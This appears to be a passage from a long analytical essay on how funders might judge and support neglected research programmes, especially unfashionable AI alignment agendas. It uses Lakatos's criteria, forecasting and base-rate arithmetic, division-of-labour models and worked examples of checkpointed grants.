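For Lakatos, a programme is degenerating if its new versions predict nothing new or their new predictions keep failing. Its members may be busy, but mostly with explaining awkward facts after others have discovered them. Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet is the sort of success Lakatos had in mind.

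Steady-state cosmology initially did well on the first condition because it made specific claims about distant galaxies and radio sources that its rivals did not make. By the late 1960s, the counts of radio sources and the microwave radiation were evidence against it. Later versions, which added dust grains and cycles, mainly accommodated what astronomers already knew. Someone applying Lakatos's test would have classed the theory as degenerating by about 1970, some thirty years before Hoyle stopped working on it.

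Even this case is open to some argument, because Lakatos's test doesn't determine which theories belong to a programme. Hoyle's correct prediction about the carbon nucleus came from his theory that stars make the elements. It counts as a spectacular success for the steady-state programme only if that theory is treated as part of the programme.

Cyc was an engineering project, so the predictions about it concerned what the system would be able to do. Lenat kept making bold predictions, which met the first condition, but the important ones kept failing, so Cyc did not meet the second. Lakatos described early Marxism the same way.

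Lakatos had another version of the test that suits Cyc even better. He developed it for the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to show how evidence makes theories more probable. Carnap's work did not predict observations, so Lakatos looked at which problems it solved. It is a good sign if researchers end up solving something more important than they set out to solve, and a bad sign if they solve only problems that their own approach created. Many of Cyc's 1,100 reasoning modules partly fit the second description, because the staff wrote them to get around the slowness of Cyc's general reasoner, though they also helped to answer customers' questions. But by 2001, when Lenat was again promising independent learning within a few years, both versions of the test counted against the project.

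This second version also suits agent foundations better, since the field produces theorems instead of observations. Logical induction solved a problem that existed before MIRI, because mathematicians have to judge unproved statements. Pricing statements about the market's own prices is closer to a problem the method created. Whether the work was progressive depends on how many of its results solve problems that already existed, and people who know the mathematics would disagree about that.

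### Feyerabend's objection

Paul Feyerabend thought that nobody could use Lakatos's test to decide when to abandon a research programme. He made this objection in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), edited by Lakatos and Musgrave, which also contains Lakatos's main account of the test. A degenerating programme may be about to recover, so the test can guide decisions only if it comes with a time limit. But any limit is arbitrary, because someone allowed to wait ten years for a recovery can always ask why they should not wait eleven.

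Lakatos accepted that degenerating programmes can recover. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working with his encouragement, judged that the attempt to explain differences in average IQ between groups by their environments was degenerating. Thirteen years later James Flynn showed that scores had risen far too much from one generation to the next for genes to be the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as a spectacular vindication of the programme Urbach had dismissed.

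Neural networks would have posed the same problem. A fair-minded reviewer could have called the programme degenerating in 1975, when nobody could train hidden units, or in 2004, when the unsupervised methods many supporters favoured had little success on the problems most researchers cared about.

Lakatos replied in 1971 that staying with a degenerating programme can be rational, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as its supporters admit how badly it has done and how risky it is to continue. But he thought journals should refuse to publish their papers and foundations should refuse to fund them.

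This is a reasonable answer to half of the objection. It requires holdouts to keep an honest record but gives them no rule for when to give up. By that standard Lenat was entitled to continue with Cyc, but his 2015 statement that the knowledge pump was 95% primed was harder to defend. MIRI did better in 2020, when it announced that its secret research had largely failed.

Lakatos's advice to foundations still requires them to tell success from failure in advance. A funder has to decide in a particular year, and a programme without money or journals has little chance to recover. If CIFAR had followed the advice in 2004, it might well have turned Hinton down. Lakatos's test is useful for describing a programme's record so far, but gives only weak evidence about the next twenty years.

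### Forecasters who were right about something extreme

Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that having been right when nearly everyone else was wrong can be a sign of poor judgement. Such a success could therefore mislead a funder who finds a programme hard to judge and judges the person instead.

The data came from the *Wall Street Journal*'s regular survey of economists and two laboratory experiments. According to a newspaper account quoted in FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011), about fifty economists took part in each survey, and the survey data ran from July 2002 to July 2005. An outcome counted as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast. Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse records overall. In the interview *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013),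 Denrell said that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts (six) missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

The interview also describes Sung Won Sohn, whose forecast was the closest in the last period of the data. He had expected high inflation partly because he had visited a Californian jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

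Fang's explanation, in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, is that people who overreact to signals make more extreme forecasts. A simplified model shows why some of those forecasts will come true. Let X be the distance between the outcome and the consensus forecast, with X normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Each forecaster sees a signal

S = X + noise

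where the noise is independent of X and varies just as much. The best forecast is S/2, because on average half of any unusual signal is noise. An overreacting forecaster takes the signal at face value and predicts S. Suppose that a forecast or outcome above 2 counts as extreme.

| In 10,000 forecasts | Careful forecaster (S/2) | Overreacting forecaster (S) |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.5 | 1 |
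| Extreme forecasts | 23 | 786 |
| Extreme forecasts that came true | 14 | 144 |
| Share of extreme forecasts that came true | 61% | 18% |

The overreacting forecaster has twice the average squared error but ten times as many impressive successes. If there are equal numbers of each type, someone who picks a forecaster because of one such success will pick an overreacting one about ten times in eleven. But someone who also knows how many extreme forecasts each person made can see that the careful forecaster's are much more reliable, as the last row shows.

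One correct unpopular claim is good evidence for a person's next one only if that person has not also made many that were wrong. Accounts of vindicated holdouts usually leave out the number of wrong ones. Marshall became famous for one unpopular claim and was right about it. Hoyle was right about carbon in 1953, but he was already defending the steady-state theory. Physicists who had doubted him about carbon had good reason to read his cosmology carefully, but much less reason to believe it. Hinton was right about networks that learn, but often wrong about which ones would work best.

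The comparison with economists has limits. The survey covers only three years, and its most striking figure is about one person. Denrell contrasts sprinting, where an unskilled person will never win an Olympic final, with trading stocks, where luck can produce a big winner. Science is somewhere between the two. Scientists also have to explain why they expect something surprising, and they can spend years making it work, whereas an economist cannot make inflation rise. When a scientist's reasons are available, they are better evidence than having been right once before.

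### What eight chosen cases can show

The comparison table's small and selective sample is a more basic problem than its uncertain entries. The table contains four successes, four failures and one undecided case, all included because they are well known. With so few cases, some traits will by chance seem to separate the successes from the failures.

Suppose that a trait has nothing to do with success and that each case has an even chance of having it. The chance that it separates the eight decided cases perfectly, in either direction, is

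2 × (1/2)⁸ ≈ 0.8%

That sounds reassuring, but people usually accept a pattern with one exception. There are 18 ways out of 256 to get at most one, so the chance rises to 7%. They also consider many traits. Someone who tries twenty independent ones has a chance of

1 − (1 − 18/256)²⁰ ≈ 77%

of finding at least one that seems to work. Twenty is not many if you start asking about the leader's age, the size of the team, the country and whether the critics were rude.

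Selection can also create a false pattern. In the table, the two most expensive projects, Cyc and the Fifth Generation, both failed, and three of the four winners were cheap for most of their history. This doesn't show that holdouts do better on small budgets, because people are more likely to remember expensive failures than cheap ones.

Suppose there are 1,000 holdouts, half with cheap projects and half with expensive ones, and 2% of each half are vindicated. Suppose also that people remember all 20 successes, 10% of the expensive failures and 1% of the cheap ones.

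| | Vindicated and remembered | Failed and remembered | Apparent success rate | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 10 | About 5 | 67% | 2% |
| Expensive | 10 | 49 | 17% | 2% |

Cheap projects seem four times as likely to succeed, although cost doesn't affect their chances. The apparent effect of openness might be misleading in a similar way, because a secret project that fails early may leave nothing to remember.

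A better check is to test the trait on new cases. Scott Alexander suggested such a trait in *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus* (2015), where he noticed that creationists and opponents of vaccines meet furious opposition, while the contrarians he respected met something closer to boredom. He immediately gave a counterexample. Astronomers ignore the creator of Time Cube, a website claiming that each day is really four days at once, but he is not a neglected genius.

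The cases here don't support the idea either. Cold fusion met furious opposition, but so did Bretz's flood hypothesis, and gastroenterologists were not indifferent to Marshall. Outsiders mostly ignored Cyc. Alexander's observation may still help in judging whether experts have examined a claim, because silence often means that nobody has looked, but it doesn't show what they would find.

Business writers have long looked for traits that successes share. Lifchits and colleagues give the example of *In Search of Excellence*, a 1982 bestseller that examined a set of successful companies. The comparison table improves on this approach by including failures, though these failures are famous too. The table can still rule things out. Steady-state cosmology was open to tests and failed, so being open to tests can't guarantee success, however the cases were chosen.

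### One programme, five estimates

Even with perfect records, anyone estimating a programme's chances from past cases has to decide which cases are similar enough to count. This is the reference-class problem, and it has no general solution because every programme belongs to many classes at once.

Take agent foundations, whose main claim is still undecided. The table below estimates its chance of vindication from five classes. With k successes in n cases, it uses Laplace's rule,

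(k + 1) / (n + 2)

which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure so that a very small sample never gives an estimate of 0% or 100%.

| Reference class | Successes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Decided cases in the comparison table | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| The AI programmes among them | 1 of 3 | 40% |
| The AI programmes based on logic | 0 of 2 | 25% |
| Promising medical claims that led to licensed treatments | 5 of 101 | 6% |
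| Physics papers with at most one citation a year for ten years that later became well cited | 389 of 1,035,533 | 0.04% |

The highest estimate is more than a thousand times the lowest. The arithmetic is correct, but none of the reference classes is very suitable. The first three consist of cases selected for their fame, and the other two count licences and citations instead of vindications.

Reference classes that resemble the programme more closely contain fewer cases. "AI programmes based on logic" describes agent foundations better than "neglected physics papers" does, though still poorly, since MIRI was not trying to build an AI by writing rules. That class has only two members, and both failed. Two failures can't reliably distinguish a 3% success rate from a 50% one, because they would be very likely at 3% but would still happen one time in four at 50%.

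People also tend to choose a reference class after they have made up their minds. A supporter of agent foundations can compare it with the work of Turing and Shannon, who described computation and communication mathematically before most of the machines existed, while a critic can compare it with Cyc. Both comparisons are partly right, and each person can call the other's superficial.

It helps to write down the reference class before counting and to explain why its members should have similar chances of success. Programmes that needed a theory to work on the first attempt, with no way to test it beforehand, make a better class than programmes with stubborn leaders, which may have little else in common, because that need plausibly affects whether a programme succeeds. Anyone who still can't choose between several reasonable classes should report the whole range of estimates, because an average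 of 50% and 0.04% would hide the disagreement.

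## What a low base rate means for funding unfashionable alignment agendas

Suppose a funder estimates that an unfashionable alignment agenda has a 2% chance of being right. Nobody has measured that rate, and a careful person could defend a figure several times higher or lower. But even if the funder knew that 2% was correct, they still wouldn't know whether to fund the work.

One reason is that a funder can support more than one agenda. If fifty agendas each have an independent 2% chance, the chance that at least one is right is

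1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

This is the calculation behind AE Studio's "many shots on goal", with half as many approaches and twice the chance for each.

Real agendas are unlikely to be independent, though. Suppose each one relies on an assumption about how advanced AI will work, and this assumption has a 20% chance of being true. If it is true, the agenda has a 10% chance of being right, and otherwise it has none. Each agenda still has a 2% chance of being right, but the chance that at least one is right depends on how many share an assumption.

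| Fifty agendas, each with a 2% chance | Chance that at least one is right |
|---|---|
| All independent | 64% |
| Five groups of ten, with one assumption for each group | 50% |
| One assumption for all fifty | 20% |
| All right or all wrong together | 2% |

In every row, one agenda in fifty is right on average. But if all fifty share an assumption, there is an 80% chance that none is right and a 20% chance that about five are. A fifth solution to the same problem is worth much less than the first.

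AE Studio's list of ten neglected approaches shows how easily this happens. Five of them draw directly on neuroscience or on brain–computer interfaces, which the company was developing before it moved into alignment. One would copy the mechanisms behind human empathy, and another would train AI on signals from people's brains. If studying the brain turns out to be of little use for alignment, several of these will probably fail together. That would leave other approaches on the list largely unaffected, including software designs that come with proofs of safety and lobbying governments to fund alignment research. A funder who already supports three brain-based agendas should usually choose one of these other approaches over a fourth.

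Doubt about the base rate has a similar effect. Fifty independent agendas have about a 10% chance of producing a success if the true rate is 0.2%, and more than a 99% chance if it is 10%. Adding more agendas does not protect a funder against misjudging the rate they all share.

### Dividing researchers between approaches

Philosophers of science have studied how many people should work on the less promising of two approaches. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, starts with phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things released. He imagines that one experiment in 1787 shifted the evidence from 51–49 in favour of phlogiston to 51–49 against it, and that every rational chemist immediately changed sides. Each chemist would have chosen reasonably, but chemistry would have been badly organised, because nobody would have been working on a theory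 with nearly an even chance of being right.

His model has N researchers and two methods. If n people use the first method, its chance of success is

p₁(1 − e^(−kn))

where p₁ is its chance with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly effort pays off. The second method has the same formula, with p₂ and the other N − n people. For simplicity, Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed. Each new person adds less than the last, so the best division is the one at which an extra person would add equally to either method. This gives

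n = N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂)/(2k)

and some people should use the weaker method whenever ln(p₁/p₂) is less than kN.

Suppose there are 100 researchers, k is 0.05, and with unlimited effort the main approach has a 60% chance of success and the unfashionable one has 2%. The best division puts 84 people on the main approach and 16 on the unfashionable one, because the main approach is so crowded that the last 16 people would add only half a percentage point to its chances. Moving them raises the total chance of success only from 59.6% to 60.2%. In a field of fewer than about 70 people, the best division puts everyone on the main approach.

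Kitcher also argued that selfish researchers might divide themselves sensibly. If everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning a prize, a method becomes less attractive as more people adopt it. With chances of 50% and 30%, prize-seekers would split 66 to 34, close to the best division of 55 to 45. But he noted that this works only if the weaker method's chances are not too small. In the example with the 2% approach, someone working on it alone would have about a 0.1% chance of the prize, compared with 0.6% for each person on the main approach, so nobody would switch. At odds like these, researchers seeking a prize will not become holdouts, so a field that wants holdouts will have to pay them or rely on stubborn people.

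A different version of the model covers methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. One person who switches to such a method wastes their effort, but a laboratory head who brings a whole team may not. This is a problem for the plan to back fifty agendas, because funding one person on each may produce nothing if each needs five.

Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, object that researchers do not know these curves. They also doubt that the curves describe anything objective, since phlogiston theory was wrong from the start and never had a real 49% chance of success. The numbers must then be people's estimates, which differ. When Muldoon and Weisberg gave 500 simulated researchers varying beliefs about how quickly effort would pay off, up to 12% chose the wrong project, always with too many on the easier one. With only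 50 researchers, too many chose the harder one. A small field could therefore have too many people on its hardest problems.

### Credit for coming first

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) applies similar reasoning to the priority rule, the custom of giving nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He explains the rule as a way of distributing researchers among competing programmes, and thinks it works especially well when a second success would add little to the first.

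To see why, suppose two programmes have independent chances P₁ and P₂. The chance that at least one succeeds is

P₁ + P₂ − P₁P₂

so someone who raises P₂ by a small amount d raises the total by only d(1 − P₁). Work on the second programme matters only if the first one fails. The best division therefore favours the stronger programme more than it would if each success were valuable separately. The priority rule pushes people in the same direction, because they get credit only if their programme succeeds and gets there first.

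The factor 1 − P₁ matters a great deal in alignment. Someone who gives mainstream methods a 90% chance of working will think an alternative is useful one time in ten, while someone who gives them a 10% chance will think it is useful nine times in ten. They can agree about the alternative's own prospects and still value it very differently.

The models of Kitcher and Strevens assume that researchers know what everyone else is working on, and Muldoon and Weisberg tested whether they need to. They scattered 500 simulated researchers over a surface and let each see only the colleagues within a certain distance. When everyone could see everyone else, they divided themselves well between an easier project and a harder one. When they could see only about half that far, most chose the easier project, and at less than a third of the distance, nobody chose the harder one. Each researcher saw only a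 few people on the easier project and concluded that it needed help. In those simulations, researchers' rewards depended on how much they improved a project's chances, and Muldoon and Weisberg argue that the priority rule would make the crowding worse.

Researchers also disagree about what would show that someone had solved alignment. The priority rule can reward a success only if people recognise it, so credit is likely to go to whatever results they can see.

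### When a group gives up too soon

Zollman (2007) studied how scientists share results instead of how they earn rewards. In his model, doctors choose between an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. They know the old drug's success rate but think the new one's could be either 50.1% or 49.9%. They prescribe whichever drug they think is better and learn from their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to.

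Evidence about the new drug comes only from doctors who prescribe it. A run of unlucky results can therefore persuade a closely connected group to abandon it, after which they get no more evidence that could correct them. Groups whose members talked to fewer colleagues took longer to agree, but were more often right.

Zollman found in a 2010 follow-up that stubbornness can also keep people from abandoning a good option. But people who are both stubborn and poorly informed can disagree for too long. His historical example was the popular story that Eddy Palmer led scientists to abandon the bacterial theory of ulcers. Radomski and colleagues dispute that story, so the example supports the model less than it seemed to.

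The main criticism is in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor ran the model with many more settings, at least 10,000 times for each, and found that limiting communication helps only when learning is very hard, with few researchers, little data at a time and a tiny difference between the options. Otherwise, it just slows everyone down.

The difference in Zollman's example is tiny. A drug with a success rate of 50.1% will cure fewer than half of a batch of 1,000 patients about 46% of the time. If its rate were 55%, that would happen in fewer than one batch in a thousand.

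Theoretical work on alignment resembles the hard case in some ways, since few people do it and the evidence is weak. But in the model, everyone who sticks with the unpopular drug produces new data about it. An alignment theorist can work for ten years without producing evidence a sceptic would accept, and in that case keeping a few people on the theory does not protect the field from a mistake in the same way.

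### Correct ideas that arrive too late

Zollman found a trade-off between getting the right answer and getting it quickly. Speed matters a great deal if a solution has to be ready before AI becomes too powerful to correct.

Suppose that a correct but unpopular idea takes 30 years on average to gain acceptance, and that it has the same chance every year. The share of correct ideas that the field accepts within T years is then

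1 − e^(−T/30)

which is about 15% for five years. The last column of the table applies this to fifty independent agendas with a 2% chance each.

| Years available | Correct ideas accepted in time | Chance that at least one of fifty agendas is right and accepted in time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 6% |
| 3 | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 15% | 14% |
| 10 | 28% | 25% |
| 30 | 63% | 47% |
| No limit | 100% | 64% |

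The 30-year period is an assumption, but it seems reasonable. Neural networks, continental drift, ulcer bacteria and mRNA medicine took between 12 and almost 60 years to gain acceptance, so none would have met a five-year deadline. Assuming a constant yearly chance of acceptance may also overstate a new agenda's prospects, because it has to develop its ideas before anyone can accept them.

Some people building advanced AI expect it well within five years. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He had said in April that it was very likely within five years, and two months later that it would take three to five, according to the Chinese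 news report *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026). Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, considers "minimal AGI" at least as likely as not by 2028. On the assumptions in the table, the field would accept only 6–10% of correct unpopular ideas within Hassabis's two to three years.

Hassabis and Legg could be wrong, and their company benefits when people believe AGI is close. They also define AGI differently. A system with ordinary human abilities might still be easy to correct, which would leave more time. But a funder who gives these forecasts even moderate weight should not plan as though a new agenda had thirty years.

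One reply from supporters of slow research is that partial results can help long before the whole field agrees. Neural networks were reading cheques in the 1990s, and antibiotics had cured some patients' ulcers before the 1994 expert panel recommended them. Only a few AI companies need to adopt an alignment method, which could happen much sooner than general acceptance. This is a good reply for agendas whose partial results are useful on their own, but it doesn't apply to an agenda that needs a complete theory before any of it works.

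Governments might also slow AI development, as MIRI now hopes. If three years remain and a halt adds ten, the share of correct ideas accepted in time rises from 10% to 35%, though mainstream research would have ten more years too. A supporter who makes this argument should include the chance of a halt in the estimate rather than assume that one will happen.

The most interesting reply is that AI systems can now prove theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades, so a mathematical agenda may need far less time than before. The time saved depends on how much of the delay came from the mathematics. Suppose AI makes the mathematics ten times faster and nothing else changes.

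| Share of the 30 years that was mathematics | New average wait | Correct ideas accepted within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24.6 years | 18% |
| 50% | 16.5 years | 26% |
| 80% | 8.4 years | 45% |

Even in the middle row, most correct ideas arrive too late, because people also have to choose the right definitions, connect them to real AI systems and persuade developers. AI may speed up those steps too, but it may also speed up AI development and bring the deadline closer. Faster mathematics can also help a funder by showing sooner that an agenda's central conjecture is false.

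### The argument about easy problems

John Wentworth's streetlight argument in *The Field of AI Alignment* includes a model of how a field could come to work mostly on easy problems without anyone intending it. Alice and Bob are new to alignment research. Alice studies how to get an AI to reveal what it knows when people cannot check its answers. After a few months she correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge which is right. He gets some small results, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him.

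This selection could be strong. Suppose that 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and that 70% of the first group and 20% of the second give up each year. After three years, about 3 people are left on the hard problems and 51 on the easy ones. About 95% of the remaining people are then working on easy problems, even though equal numbers started on each.

The same selection affects the three people who are left. Some may have stayed because they found a way into the problem, but others may have stayed because, unlike Alice, they did not notice that they had not found one, so their persistence does not show who has.

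Wentworth also describes "flinching", in which a researcher glimpses the hard part of a problem, doesn't know how to start, turns to something easier and comes up with an excuse afterwards. This probably happens, but it is a poor argument against any particular person, because he treats most reasons for choosing a manageable problem as possible excuses. He also assumes that most of the field is doing this and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. He acknowledges that selection would favour easy problems even if they were the right ones to work on.

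One commenter compared critics like Wentworth to the language researchers who dismissed neural networks as learning only surface patterns and making no progress on real understanding. Those researchers could point to real mistakes, but they were wrong to conclude that the approach was leading nowhere. The commenter added that at least 90% of the papers at a big AI conference are useless for building general AI, yet the field has advanced alarmingly fast.

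Wentworth replied that every field produces a lot of bad work, but that in alignment the bad work is also the most influential. The commenter answered that this had once been true of AI too, since many academics looked down on simply making models bigger. They ended up closer to agreement. Both thought that interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, might eventually reach the central problems. Much of their disagreement about it was over time, since Wentworth thought it would need about ten times as long as the field seems to have.

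Both mainstream alignment researchers and the theorists can compare themselves to the neural network researchers. The mainstream researchers use a similar method, since they build things, test them and improve them without waiting for a theory. But the theorists are closer to Hinton in working on an approach that most of the field doesn't pursue.

Each side can also compare the other to Cyc. A mainstream researcher can point out that Lenat, like the theorist, kept believing that learning from data would never be enough without a deeper foundation, even as networks improved. A theorist can answer that Cyc's staff produced more assertions every year and fixed one problem at a time without getting closer to a machine that could read. Similarly, a company could publish many sound safety results without learning how to control a system more capable than its staff.

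Both comparisons point to a real danger, but a funder can't tell from them which side faces it. Cyc's record looked bad because Lenat had said what the system would do and when. A funder could ask both sides to be as specific. Mainstream researchers could say which results would convince them that their methods will fail on more capable systems. Theorists could name a fault in a real system that their theory should help someone find. If one side won't answer, the funder learns more from that than from the side's resemblance to a famous failure.

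### Two ways to protect neglected work

Wentworth would recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. In Zollman's terms, this would reduce the number of connections, so the new group would be less likely to copy everyone else but would also receive less criticism. Cold fusion researchers also formed a separate community, and they rarely corrected one another.

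AE Studio prefers to search widely. It planned small prizes for plausible ideas that few people were working on, including ideas their proposers had no time to pursue. It also suggests that some approaches are neglected because alignment researchers tend to come from mathematics and computer science and may not see the best research on the brain. This kind of explanation is useful because a funder can check it. If several able neuroscientists have already tried an idea and given up, it is neglected for a different and more worrying reason.

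The company described its list as first guesses and admitted that many could be wrong. This is a sensible attitude towards approaches with a 1% chance of success, but it makes it more important that someone later stops funding the ones that do not work.

### A grant with checkpoints

Imagine a funder with $50 million and a large supply of independent agendas, each with a 2% chance of being right. An agenda costs $500,000 a year and needs ten years. The funder could commit the full $5 million to each of ten agendas. The chance that at least one of them is right is

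1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

Alternatively, the funder could pay for two years, at a cost of $1 million, and continue only if the agenda passes a test agreed at the start. Suppose that 80% of right agendas pass and 20% of wrong ones do. The share that pass is

0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.2 = 21.2%

so the average cost of an agenda is $1 million + 0.212 × $4 million, or about $1.85 million. The funder can then start 27 agendas instead of ten. Each has a 1.6% chance of being right and also passing, which gives a 35% chance that at least one right agenda gets its full ten years. The checkpoint nearly doubles the funder's chance of success for the same money.

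This depends on how good the test is.

| Plan | Agendas started | Chance that a right agenda gets all ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended commitment | 10 | 18% |
| Checkpoint that 80% of right agendas and 20% of wrong ones pass | 27 | 35% |
| Checkpoint that 40% of right agendas and 20% of wrong ones pass | 27 | 19% |
| Checkpoint that half of each pass | 16 | 15% |

If the test is weak, the funder does no better than with open-ended commitments, and if it is useless, the funder does worse. Many correct ideas would have failed an early test, probably including neural networks in 1975 and Karikó's work in the 1990s. Two years of funding may also be too short for a researcher to leave a secure job.

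A bad checkpoint could also cause the problem that Wentworth describes. If the test is to publish three papers, Bob will pass and Alice will not. A better test concerns the hardest part of the agenda. The funder and the researcher could choose a problem that predates the agenda and agree on what progress would look like after two years. In Wentworth's story, Alice's discovery that she was stuck was useful, but nobody pays her for it. The funder could also agree to count convincingly showing that the approach cannot work as a success, and to then give the researcher money to try something else.

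Feyerabend objected that any time limit is arbitrary. This is a serious problem for a philosopher who wants to say when a theory is dead, but less serious for a funder, who only has to decide whether the next $4 million would probably do more good elsewhere. The researcher can continue with other support and apply again with new results.

The funder also doesn't need to rank agendas precisely before the first stage. Shaw (2021), writing about Feyerabend, outlines a system for distributing research money by lottery. A lottery among proposals that meet a basic standard would suit the first two years, when reviewers know least and are most likely to choose whatever is familiar. It would make less sense at the checkpoint, when reviewers have evidence to use.

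Open-ended support is still right for research that needs most of its money upfront, for instance to build an instrument. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser describe grants as upfront payments for promising but uncertain research. A checkpoint after two years has little value if stopping then would save almost nothing. Most of the cost of mathematical alignment research is salaries, so stopping early would save much of the money. With only a few years left before very capable AI, the first checkpoint should probably come after six months or a year.

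The possible benefits also matter. An agenda might cost $5 million and have a 2% chance of being right, a 15% chance of being accepted in time if it is right, and a 40% chance of being needed because mainstream methods fail. If these are independent, all three happen about 0.12% of the time, so the expected benefit exceeds the cost if success would be worth more than about $4 billion. Preventing a global catastrophe would be worth far more than that. But the same reasoning would justify almost any project that promised to save the world, much as the "Big Bang, Low Bar" rule would justify funding cold fusion. The funder still has to ask whether another $5 million would achieve more in mainstream research or in a different neglected agenda.

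### Moving an agenda above or below the base rate

A base rate is the starting point for an estimate. A 2% chance that an agenda is right means odds of 1 to 49, and new evidence multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the agenda is right than if it is wrong. Right agendas pass the better checkpoint four times as often as wrong ones, so passing it raises the odds to 4 to 49, a chance of about 7.5%.

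Evidence should move an estimate a long way only if it would be much more common for right agendas than for wrong ones.

| What a funder learns | Effect on the estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters predicted a surprising result, and it happened | Raises it | Wrong agendas can do this only by luck |
| People outside the agenda use its results for their own work | Raises it | They have less reason to be generous than its supporters do |
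| The agenda lacks something that is becoming cheaper or better | Raises it a little | Computing power was improving in 1990, but nobody knew how much networks needed |
| Few people have tried the approach, for reasons unrelated to its merits | Raises it a little | Its unpopularity is then weaker evidence against it |
| Supporters missed their own targets or changed what counts as success | Lowers it | Cyc's "doneness" came to mean that people had entered the knowledge |
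| Similar agendas failed because of an assumption that this one shares | Lowers it | The assumption may be false |
| The agenda works only if several uncertain claims are all true | Lowers it | Five independent claims with an even chance each are all true only 3% of the time |
| Critics ridicule it, or its leader has refused to give up for twenty years | Hardly changes it | Both are common among people who were wrong |

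Secrecy is harder to classify because it prevents outsiders from finding mistakes but does not make an idea less likely to be true. Good news from inside a secret project should therefore count for less.

A funder should also separate the chance that an agenda is right from the chance that it will be useful. Learning that AGI will probably arrive in three years reduces the value of a theory of agents that needs fifteen years, and increases the relative value of one that could help developers next year, but it doesn't make either theory less true.

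Evidence can add up quickly, but only if the pieces are independent. Passing two separate checkpoints of the better kind would raise the odds to 16 to 49, or about 25%. If both depended on the same theorem, the second would add very little. To get from 2% to an even chance, an agenda needs evidence 49 times as likely if the agenda is right as if it is wrong. A programme in its first few years will rarely have that much.
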